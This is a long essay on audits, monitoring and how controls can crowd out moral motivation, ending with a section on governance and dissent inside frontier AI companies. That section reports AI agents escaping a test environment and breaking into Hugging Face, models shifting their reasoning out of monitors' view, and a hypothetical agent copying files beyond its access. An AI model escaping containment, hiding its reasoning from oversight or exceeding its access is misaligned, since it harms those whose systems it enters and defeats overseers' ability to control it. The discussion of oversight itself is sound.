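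Andersen's staff also had permanent offices in Enron's building, and several of Enron's finance executives had previously worked for Andersen. Working on site gives auditors better access to information, but it can also make them more like colleagues. Embedding evaluators in AI companies has the same attraction and the same risk. The psychologist Max Bazerman and others have argued that auditors who are closely involved with a client can't remain impartial even if they try. The Gujarat result suggests that bias is at least partly a response to incentives, though auditors who visit a factory three days a year don't know their client as well as Andersen did.

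Large accounting firms reviewed each other's work, but this check was weak as well. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Enron's auditor, Andersen, published a favourable review by Deloitte. Andersen's staff had by then shredded large numbers of documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but Andersen had already lost almost all its clients and staff.

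The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also changed the rules for auditors. It created a regulator that can inspect, investigate and fine them, and it limits the other services they can sell to companies they audit. Directors from outside management must choose the auditor and agree the fee, but the company still pays it. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests regular changes would not have been enough if the company still chose the next auditor.

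### Misconduct that auditors don't look for

An official who expects an audit can give up misconduct or move it somewhere the auditor won't look. The auditors in Olken's villages checked the financial records and the road itself, but not whom the project employed. In villages where an audit was certain, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since only about 30 per cent of households in the survey had someone who worked on the road for pay.

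Olken thinks officials who feared an audit were more likely giving jobs to relatives as favours, in place of the money they could no longer safely steal, than hiring people they trusted to work well. He doesn't claim to have proved it, but relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, and audits didn't make officials more likely to hire villagers with many other social connections, who should have been reliable for similar reasons.

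After Sarbanes-Oxley, some companies used fewer accounting tricks but cut research to improve their figures. They may have shifted their efforts in a similar way. In Gujarat, factories knew when their auditor would visit, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. Unannounced rechecks made this riskier.

In Brazil, however, Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better after an audit, and found no support for this. They also found no reduction in ordinary mismanagement. This is less surprising, because a mayor who fears prison can more easily stop taking bribes than become a competent administrator.

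### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often check an organisation's paperwork instead of its conduct. Auditors usually can't observe every lesson in a school or every operation in a hospital, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation produces records to show that this system exists.

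Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the staff may change their work to suit the audit, so that a nurse spends time recording a conversation with a patient instead of continuing it. He also observed that when an audit fails, people usually ask for more auditing and seldom question whether auditing works.

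Olken's auditors found at least one problem in 90 per cent of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. In half the villages, the team hadn't kept its daily spending record properly, and in 17 per cent it didn't have enough receipts. Missing receipts don't prove theft, and an honest but disorganised team could get a worse audit report than a team that stole but kept careful records.

But poor paperwork was a useful warning of theft. Engineers found less money missing in villages where auditors scored the paperwork higher, while the auditors' scores for the physical state of the road had no clear relationship to theft. Paperwork could become a less useful warning if officials learn to forge better records. The audits seem to have done more than improve the bookkeeping, because they raised estimated spending on the roads more than they changed the spending villages reported, although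 this result was not statistically significant.

The old system in Gujarat fits Power's criticism much more closely. Auditors submitted readings in the required format and the regulator filed them, although they and the factories all agreed that the readings were unreliable. Duflo and colleagues improved the reports by sending someone to take a fresh sample from the chimney. This works well for smoke and gravel, which an outsider can measure. Power's argument is harder to answer in teaching or nursing, where much of what matters can't be sampled and tested.

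### Transparency and trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that more disclosure would restore public trust. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency doesn't prevent deception. A doctor who knows her reports will become public may write them more evasively. The public also receives more information than it can check, some of it misleading. If professionals neglect their real work to meet published targets, people have good reason to trust them less.

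The field trials partly answer this objection. Engineers found more material in the roads, and the factories' emissions fell. Officials and managers could not have achieved this by writing better reports, so they must have changed their conduct. An audit can therefore make people more trustworthy even if publishing its findings makes others trust them less.

Trusting an official less may also be the right response to an audit report. Brazilians who stopped supporting a mayor after learning of three corrupt violations were better informed. In towns with local radio, publication also helped mayors with clean records, so it doesn't lower trust in everybody. But the trials in Java and Gujarat mainly measured the effects of audits on money and pollution, and they don't show whether repeated inspections make honest people feel distrusted.

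O'Neill supported a form of accountability in which independent, well-informed people examine professional work and report on it, while professionals keep some room for judgment. The trials fit that proposal better than they fit a general demand for openness. Javanese villagers already had the right to hear how officials had spent the money, but inviting more of them to listen reduced theft much less than sending auditors did.

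## When monitoring weakens moral motivation

Suppose a hospital starts requiring its nurses to sign for every drug chart they check, and a manager inspects the signatures. A nurse who has always checked carefully may become even more careful, because a lapse could now get her into trouble. But she may also come to care less about the checks. If so, the hospital has weakened the motive that protected patients at night, when no manager is there.

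This could happen in several ways. If the hospital deducts a few dollars from her pay for each missed chart, she may treat the deduction as a price and feel that she owes nothing more once she has paid it. She may take the inspections as a sign that her managers think she is careless, and stop making an effort for them. Or she may get used to thinking about the signature instead of the patient, until it no longer occurs to her that skipping a check is wrong. All of these are crowding out, but they call for different remedies. A larger deduction might deter a nurse who regards it as a price, but it would hardly reassure one who feels distrusted.

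### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) presents the best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price, from a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock. The contract had no terms for late pick-up, and in practice a teacher had to stay behind with the child.

The researchers first counted late parents for four weeks without intervening. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

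| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at every centre that introduced the fine. After a first-week dip that also occurred at centres without the fine, it climbed for several weeks, settled at about twice its old level, and stayed there after the fine was removed. If every child attended five days a week, parents were late for about one pick-up in twenty before the fine and about one in nine after its removal.

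According to the usual explanation, summarised by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), the fine for late pickup turned the teacher's extra care into something parents could buy, and this crowded out their earlier motives. On this account, a parent who used to feel bad about keeping a teacher waiting now felt he was buying half an hour of childcare at a low price.

But Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation in which parents care only about themselves. The contract was vague, so a parent who was often late had some reason to fear a serious response, such as losing the child's place. In this account, parents inferred from the fine that the manager was lenient and would do nothing worse than charge 10 shekels, and they still believed this after she cancelled the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered a third possibility, that a teacher already waiting for one child loses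 little by waiting for two, so each parent has less reason to hurry when many others are late.

Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't choose between the commodity and lenient-manager explanations. Only the commodity explanation involves a loss of moral motivation, and it doesn't easily account for the last four weeks, when the teacher's time was free again and parents might have gone back to using it sparingly. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

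Another of their experiments supports the idea that people respond to the mere mention of money. They paid participants a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who heard nothing about extra money. That result can't be due to a lenient manager, because nobody was breaking a rule.

### Control as a sign of distrust

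Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of distrust in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), with 804 Swiss students. A player called the agent had 120 points and decided how many to give up for another player, the principal, who received two points for each one. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session, or leave the agent free to give any amount. The minimum protected the principal from a selfish agent, who would otherwise give nothing.

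However, when principals required a minimum, more than half of the agents gave no more than that. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, principals who required the lowest minimum earned half as much as those who left the agent free, and those who required the middle one earned a third less. Fewer than a third of principals required a minimum in these two conditions, so most of them seem to have expected this reaction. Most agents said afterwards that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust, and the principals who imposed it did expect less of them. When the agent then gave the bare minimum, such a principal would have felt that his low opinion was justified.

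Attempts to repeat the experiment have had weaker results. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in a note also called *The Hidden Costs of Control*, reported failing to replicate the condition with the middle minimum. With more sessions and 364 participants, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, still found results that largely conflicted with the original. The published version, by Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), covers four repetitions with 476 participants. It largely confirms Falk and Kosfeld's finding that control has hidden costs, but finds that these are usually too small to make control ineffective. The entry *The Hidden Costs of Control* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed. It is fairly safe to conclude that some people resent control and give less because of it, but a principal can't count on earning more by giving it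 up.

People may also object to greed more than to distrust. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor asked for a particular amount and could threaten a fine if the trustee returned less. When investors asked for most of the joint gain, trustees returned about 60 per cent of what they could have kept if the investor chose not to threaten a fine, but 22 per cent if the investor did threaten one. When the request left the trustee with at least half of the gain, the threat made no significant difference. A selfish trustee might also have rejected the greedy requests because paying the fine was cheaper than returning the amount requested.

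In December 2001, Boston's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. On Christmas and New Year's Day, ten times as many firefighters called in sick as the year before, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. Over the following year, firefighters took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. They were apparently angry at the new system, and the lost bonus gave them another grievance. Some may also have begun to regard the fifteen days as an allowance they were entitled to use up.

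For *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (2021), Katrin Schmelz, one of the researchers who repeated Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, surveyed 4,799 people in Germany near the end of the first lockdown. Many were more willing to accept vaccination or a contact-tracing app if it was voluntary than if the state enforced it, though few felt this way about masks. People who trusted the government objected to enforcement less often. Schmelz did not observe whether people later acted as they said they would.

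### When people stop asking what is right

People might also respond to a sanction by thinking about its cost and forgetting the moral question. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find signs of this in the games that Henrich and colleagues ran in fifteen populations. When an onlooker could fine people for giving too little, offers were significantly higher than in the plain dictator game in only two populations, and significantly lower in four. In Accra, onlookers fined 41 per cent of offers, but the offers were 30 per cent lower than when nobody could fine anyone.

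Christians and Muslims made offers 23 per cent higher in the dictator game, but this lead, too, shrank to 7 per cent of its former size with an onlooker present, while players with more children to support gave noticeably less. Players seem to have thought less about their religion's teachings and more about their own needs once they faced a possible fine. But everyone played the dictator game first and the onlooker game last, so some of the change may have come from experience with the earlier games.

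### How much monitoring is too much

If a check deters some people and discourages others, its overall effect is the sum of the two. Suppose the staff of an office submit 100 expense claims a month, and managers check them on m days, up to a maximum of ten. The number of honest claims is

(10m − m²/2) + (50 − 4m).

The first bracket is the deterrence effect, and each extra day of checks adds less to it than the day before. The second is the motivation effect. With no checks, staff make 50 claims honestly because they think they should, and each day of checks reduces that number by four.

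| Days of checks | Honest because of deterrence | Honest because of moral motivation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| 4 | 32 | 34 | 66 |
| 6 | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| 8 | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The total starts to fall with the seventh day of checks, which deters 3.5 false claims but loses 4 honest ones. A manager who compared six days of checks with none would see honest claims rise from 50 to 68 and might conclude that the checks hadn't weakened anyone's motivation. Without that loss of motivation, there would have been 92 honest claims. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that researchers often make this mistake when they find that an incentive works.

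Some people react more to the existence of a control than to its amount. Suppose the number of honest claims in the office also falls by 15 as soon as managers announce any checks at all. Three days of checks would then produce 48.5 honest claims, fewer than with no checks, and six days would produce 53. Managers should check on four to eight days or leave the staff alone. If the announcement reduced honest claims by more than 18, no amount of checking would be worthwhile.

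Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found both effects in data from a public goods game with 192 German students. Without a bonus, purely selfish players would have contributed 25 units, but the students contributed 37 on average. With a small bonus for the highest contributor, the selfish amount rose to 30 and the students gave 38. With a large bonus, the selfish amount was 50 and the students gave 53. The amount students gave beyond their own interest fell from 12 units to 8 and then to 3, even as total contributions rose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed about a fifth of the original 12 units. They had to assume that the effect of the bonus changed linearly with its size, because the data included only two sizes.

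In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined studies of more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance on average, and it was associated with somewhat more stress. The lack of an average improvement could mean that deterrence and lost motivation cancelled out, or that monitoring had little effect of either kind.

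Managers may sometimes be right to monitor more even when monitoring crowds out moral motivation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare them to a doctor who learns that a drug is weaker than he thought and may sensibly prescribe a larger dose. They also point out that people with stronger moral motivation have more of it to lose. Inspections should therefore do the least damage where people already behave badly, which may help explain why audits reduced theft in Java and pollution in Gujarat.

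### Hume's knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, an essay from the early 1740s, Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing the checks of a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He admitted it was strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this by arguing that people are more honest in private than in public life. Concern for his honour restrains a man less when he acts with a party than when he acts alone, because he is sure of his own side's approval whatever he does. Hume was writing mainly about politicians in groups, and his argument applies less well to a nurse or a parent.

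Bowles argues that institutions designed for knaves can turn people into knaves. *The Devil is in the Details* (Kranton, 2017) explains his view in *The Moral Economy* that policy makers should consider people as they are, including their possible desire to uphold social norms, and that incentives alone can't be the foundation of good government.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe how the damage could last. In their model, people tend to adopt whatever attitude they think most others hold. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents are public-spirited, and the town starts paying people to help with public work. If observers assume that a quarter of the public-spirited residents help only for the money, they will think that just 45 per cent are public-spirited. Conformity will then push people towards selfishness instead of public spirit, although at first nobody's motives have changed.

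Experiments provide some evidence that the effects last. In one public goods game, players who had experienced an incentive scheme contributed 26 per cent less after it ended than players who had never had one. But Stagnaro and colleagues found that people gave more after playing under an authority that penalised low contributions. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes accept that no experiment has yet tested the learning process in the model. They think people acquire values slowly and mostly when young, much as they acquire an accent.

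Following Hume's maxim can also protect honest people. In an experiment at Hokkaido University, students cooperated more when they learned that others who failed to cooperate would be punished, even though they couldn't be punished themselves. They seem to have been willing to cooperate all along but afraid that others would take advantage of them. An institution therefore has a reason to restrain knaves even if most people are honest.

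### What makes controls acceptable

Nearly a third of the fifty experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed found crowding in, where an incentive strengthened people's social motives. This was more common in games with more than three players. In one, Colombian villagers shared an imaginary forest. Without a fine, they took 44 per cent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine made almost no further difference, so the villagers seem to have responded to the fine as a reminder of what they owed one another.

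Whether people accept a control depends partly on how officials treat them. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. He reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, while the risk of being caught mattered much less. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. To them, fair treatment included having a chance to explain themselves and dealing with polite, impartial officials.

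Tyler's evidence is correlational and relies on what people said about their own conduct. Later trials randomly assigned police officers to treat drivers in this way at the roadside. In Queensland, drivers thought better of the police afterwards. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers who received the new treatment were slightly less trusting and less satisfied, so it may not be easy to get officers to treat people fairly by instructing them to.

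Giving people a say in the rules may also help. In an experiment with 102 Swiss students, a mild penalty for contributing too little had no significant effect when the experimenter imposed it, but contributions rose considerably when the players had voted for it. This could be because groups that vote for a penalty already contain more cooperative people. To test this, Pedro Dal Bó and colleagues had a computer sometimes overrule the vote at random in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). They still found that a rule increased cooperation more when players had chosen it.

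When a French city fined parents for collecting their children late from its day-care centres, fewer parents were late after a year, the opposite of the result in Haifa. The city had included parents in a working group and explained that the fine was a response to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. These parents had less reason to think they were buying extra childcare, and they knew they could face worse than a fine. The result therefore fits both main explanations for what happened in Haifa.

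People also respond to disapproval that carries no financial penalty. In a public goods game with American and French students, contributions rose about as much when players could only send each other points of disapproval as when they could take each other's money. Villagers in Zimbabwe gave more once others could hear what they had contributed and criticise them for it. In another experiment, weak penalties reduced cooperation when only the offender knew about them but increased it when the whole group knew, even though nobody learned the offender's name.

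Disapproval works this way only if people think they deserve it. When researchers ran a public goods game with students from sixteen places around the world, players in some places punished those who had contributed the most. This was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. People punished for contributing more than others tend to contribute less afterwards, apparently because they feel hostility instead of shame. In many of the sixteen places, players earned less on average than they would have if punishment had not been allowed.

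## What restrains AI companies from within

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as small groups of people who thought powerful AI could do enormous harm and hired others who shared that worry. In a company that small, much as in a village, people know each other, and colleagues will soon remind anyone who forgets why they came together.

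Both companies have outgrown this. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026), OpenAI's annualised sales were roughly $50 billion at the end of September 2026. Growth can dilute a shared purpose even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 120 of a company's 200 employees would resign rather than release a model they thought dangerous, and the company then hires 4,800 more people, one in ten of whom would do the same. The number who would resign rises to 600, but their share of the staff falls from 60 per cent to 12. The small company would have closed if it had lost the 120, but the large one might survive losing the 600, unless they included people it couldn't replace.

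The founders expected some of this pressure, so besides relying on good intentions, they designed unusual company structures, published pledges and encouraged staff to object. These measures are easy to keep up when they require no sacrifice, so the best evidence of whether they work comes from times when the companies had to give something up to keep them.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

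When OpenAI set up a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money, it left its nonprofit's board in control. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023, the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, and gave no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. The 2024 Ukrainian news report *OpenAI продовжує трясти* (24tv.ua) notes that Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the removal.

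The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could quit and leave it in control of a company with no employees. Their motives are hard to separate, because many thought the board had treated Altman unfairly and many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Lawyers who reviewed the affair concluded that the board had acted within its authority and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the episode isn't an example of a board losing a fight over a dangerous model. But the nonprofit's control failed the first time that using it required a major sacrifice, and the staff's loyalty to each other and to Altman helped to defeat it.

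In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 per cent and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

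On paper, these powers are stronger than those of most company boards. But at first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. A committee that wanted to halt a profitable release could also face the same threat of mass departure that the board faced in 2023.

The committee also needs people inside the company who will tell it about problems. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had left the post after less than a year. His predecessor had also moved to other work without a public announcement. OpenAI divided the team's work among several others and put an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, in charge of governance. The company said rotation would balance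 continuity with fresh perspectives. But rotation may also worsen the problem of many hands, because a risk that builds up over three years could pass through three leaders. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, gave a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a majority of its directors. The trustees own no shares, so a decision that lowers the company's value doesn't make them poorer. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a scheme based partly on the same idea. But Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees have not publicly overruled Anthropic's managers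 on anything expensive, so nobody knows whether they could do so and keep their powers.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, and to wait until the safeguards were adequate. Like the people who accept magistrates in Hume's account, Anthropic committed itself before it faced the temptation to act otherwise.

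The promise had some effect while keeping it was only moderately difficult. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards of the next level. This took a lot of engineering, but it didn't require Anthropic to stop.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, it would publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced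 models.

The argument has some force. If four companies are about equally close to building a dangerous model and one stops for six months, the other three can still build it on schedule. The company that stops bears the whole loss, and the public may gain almost nothing. This is Hume's worry about being the dupe, and someone who cares a great deal about the outcome could sincerely hold it.

The pledge is also weakest in a close race, when people would most want it to work. No company then has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under a rule like this, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not stop, and a 2024 version of the policy already let it relax a safeguard if a rival had created the same risk without one. The 2026 version extended that exception to the whole promise. The policy required the board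 to approve changes after consulting the trust, but Anthropic's structure didn't protect the pledge. As far as the public knows, Anthropic gave up the original promise without ever having stopped training a model because of it.

### Letters from staff

An employee who thinks a company is breaking its word can argue, resign or speak publicly. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign an agreement never to disparage it, although this put shares worth almost $2 million at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Kokotajlo's conduct is a very clear case of moral motivation, but the company seems to have changed course because of the publicity.

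That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold these companies to account, because governments didn't yet oversee them effectively. But confidentiality agreements allowed staff to raise concerns only with the companies themselves, and ordinary whistleblower laws covered illegal acts, while many of the risks weren't illegal.

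The thirteen signatories asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to allow open discussion of risks as long as it protected trade secrets. They also wanted employees to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They thought employees should be free to warn the public until such a channel existed. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

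A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. The OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang later counted 1,386. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of everyone working at frontier AI developers, which would imply a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000.

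Most of these people probably risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI publicly supported the aim. Nobody promised to stop work or to resign. The statement was signed by 394 OpenAI employees, fewer than the 700 who had threatened to leave in 2023, although the company had grown. Some still saw a risk, since the copy of the launch list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total.

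Even a signature that takes little effort or risk can be useful, because people often misjudge what their peers believe, as the landlords in the rental study did. After July 2026, an engineer who had privately worried about the speed of AI development knew that more than a thousand others shared her worry, including several of her industry's chief scientists. The signatories asked for an outside authority because they accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone and didn't expect restraint within one company to be enough.

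Rob Wiblin is more hopeful about pressure from staff in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a commentary from the end of 2026. He argues that it has achieved a lot for the effort people have put into it, partly because many employees want to do the right thing and partly because companies fear losing them. The OpenAI board learned in 2023 that this fear is justified. But it gives the most valuable employees influence whatever they want, whether that is safety or the return of a popular chief executive.

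### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read these steps to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. The researchers had warned colleagues that new designs could let models do more of this reasoning where people can't read it.

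They also worked closely with outsiders. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to help. Meanwhile, Balesni and Greenblatt were discussing an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't read.

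The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a news site published a story about a technique that made the reasoning of OpenAI's latest model harder to see. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

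Each describes a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and had removed anything confidential. Wang says her offence was opening an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported this within minutes.

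In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny being the source of the leak. They add that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that they encouraged employees to raise them, and that the company forgave mistakes made in good faith. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their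 dealings with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. The company says it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

The researchers received different explanations for their dismissals on the same afternoon, and Korbak says he got none in writing, which makes the reasons look like pretexts. But they had criticised OpenAI openly for some time without losing their jobs. Korbak had even posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and happy that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of colleagues who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also kept their jobs. An employer can also have a good reason to dismiss someone but act on it sooner because he is a nuisance.

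No outsider has established what information the three are supposed to have mishandled, whether any of it reached someone who shouldn't have had it, or whether OpenAI gave the same treatment to other employees who used Signal. It's also unclear what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say it was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. A dated copy of those rules would settle part of this. Messages could settle more, but the disappearing ones are gone, so neither OpenAI nor Korbak and Balesni can use them as evidence. Balesni has considered an innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that it was just a "badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people.

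The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI published a reply from research leaders who stood by the dismissals, so no independent forum has publicly heard both sides.

The dismissals may have changed how other employees behave, whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so it is safest to say less. That could hinder the embedded evaluators whom OpenAI agreed in November to admit, since they will depend partly on conversations with staff. Anthropic has given its staff clearer guidance, telling them to share information with METR except in certain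 categories, such as the design of its models.

The three employees kept raising concerns inside OpenAI even though it could dismiss them, so their own motivation seems to have held. If OpenAI's account is right, staff can still dissent safely there and the company has explained itself badly, but if the employees' account is right, dissent was safe only until it became inconvenient for the company.

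### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. They help employees act on their conscience by taking concerns outside the company. An engineer may know that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop its release. The law makes it less risky for the engineer to tell an attorney general, who has that power but doesn't know about the danger.

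California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example of whistleblower protection written for AI companies. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports.

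This leaves out many people who might notice something wrong. Suppose a technician in a data centre sees an AI agent copying files it has no reason to touch. Assessing risk isn't her job, so she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. A contractor who tests models for a few months would have even less protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

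Whether the law protects a disclosure depends on who receives it as well as what it contains. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained after the dismissals that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he knows of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. If the law covered disclosures to any outside expert, an employee could pass trade secrets to someone with ties to a competitor. But few officials can judge whether a model's reasoning is becoming unreadable, while METR's staff can. The 2024 signatories wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to an expert organisation, which would have dealt with both problems.

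Bullock spoke before the three researchers had given their side. They deny disclosing secrets, and Korbak believes he lost his job over warnings he gave inside the company. SB 53 can protect internal warnings, so a claim based on them might be stronger if he had reasonable cause to believe that what he described posed a catastrophic danger. Under California law, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to his dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. OpenAI would then have to show a court the evidence it has kept private.

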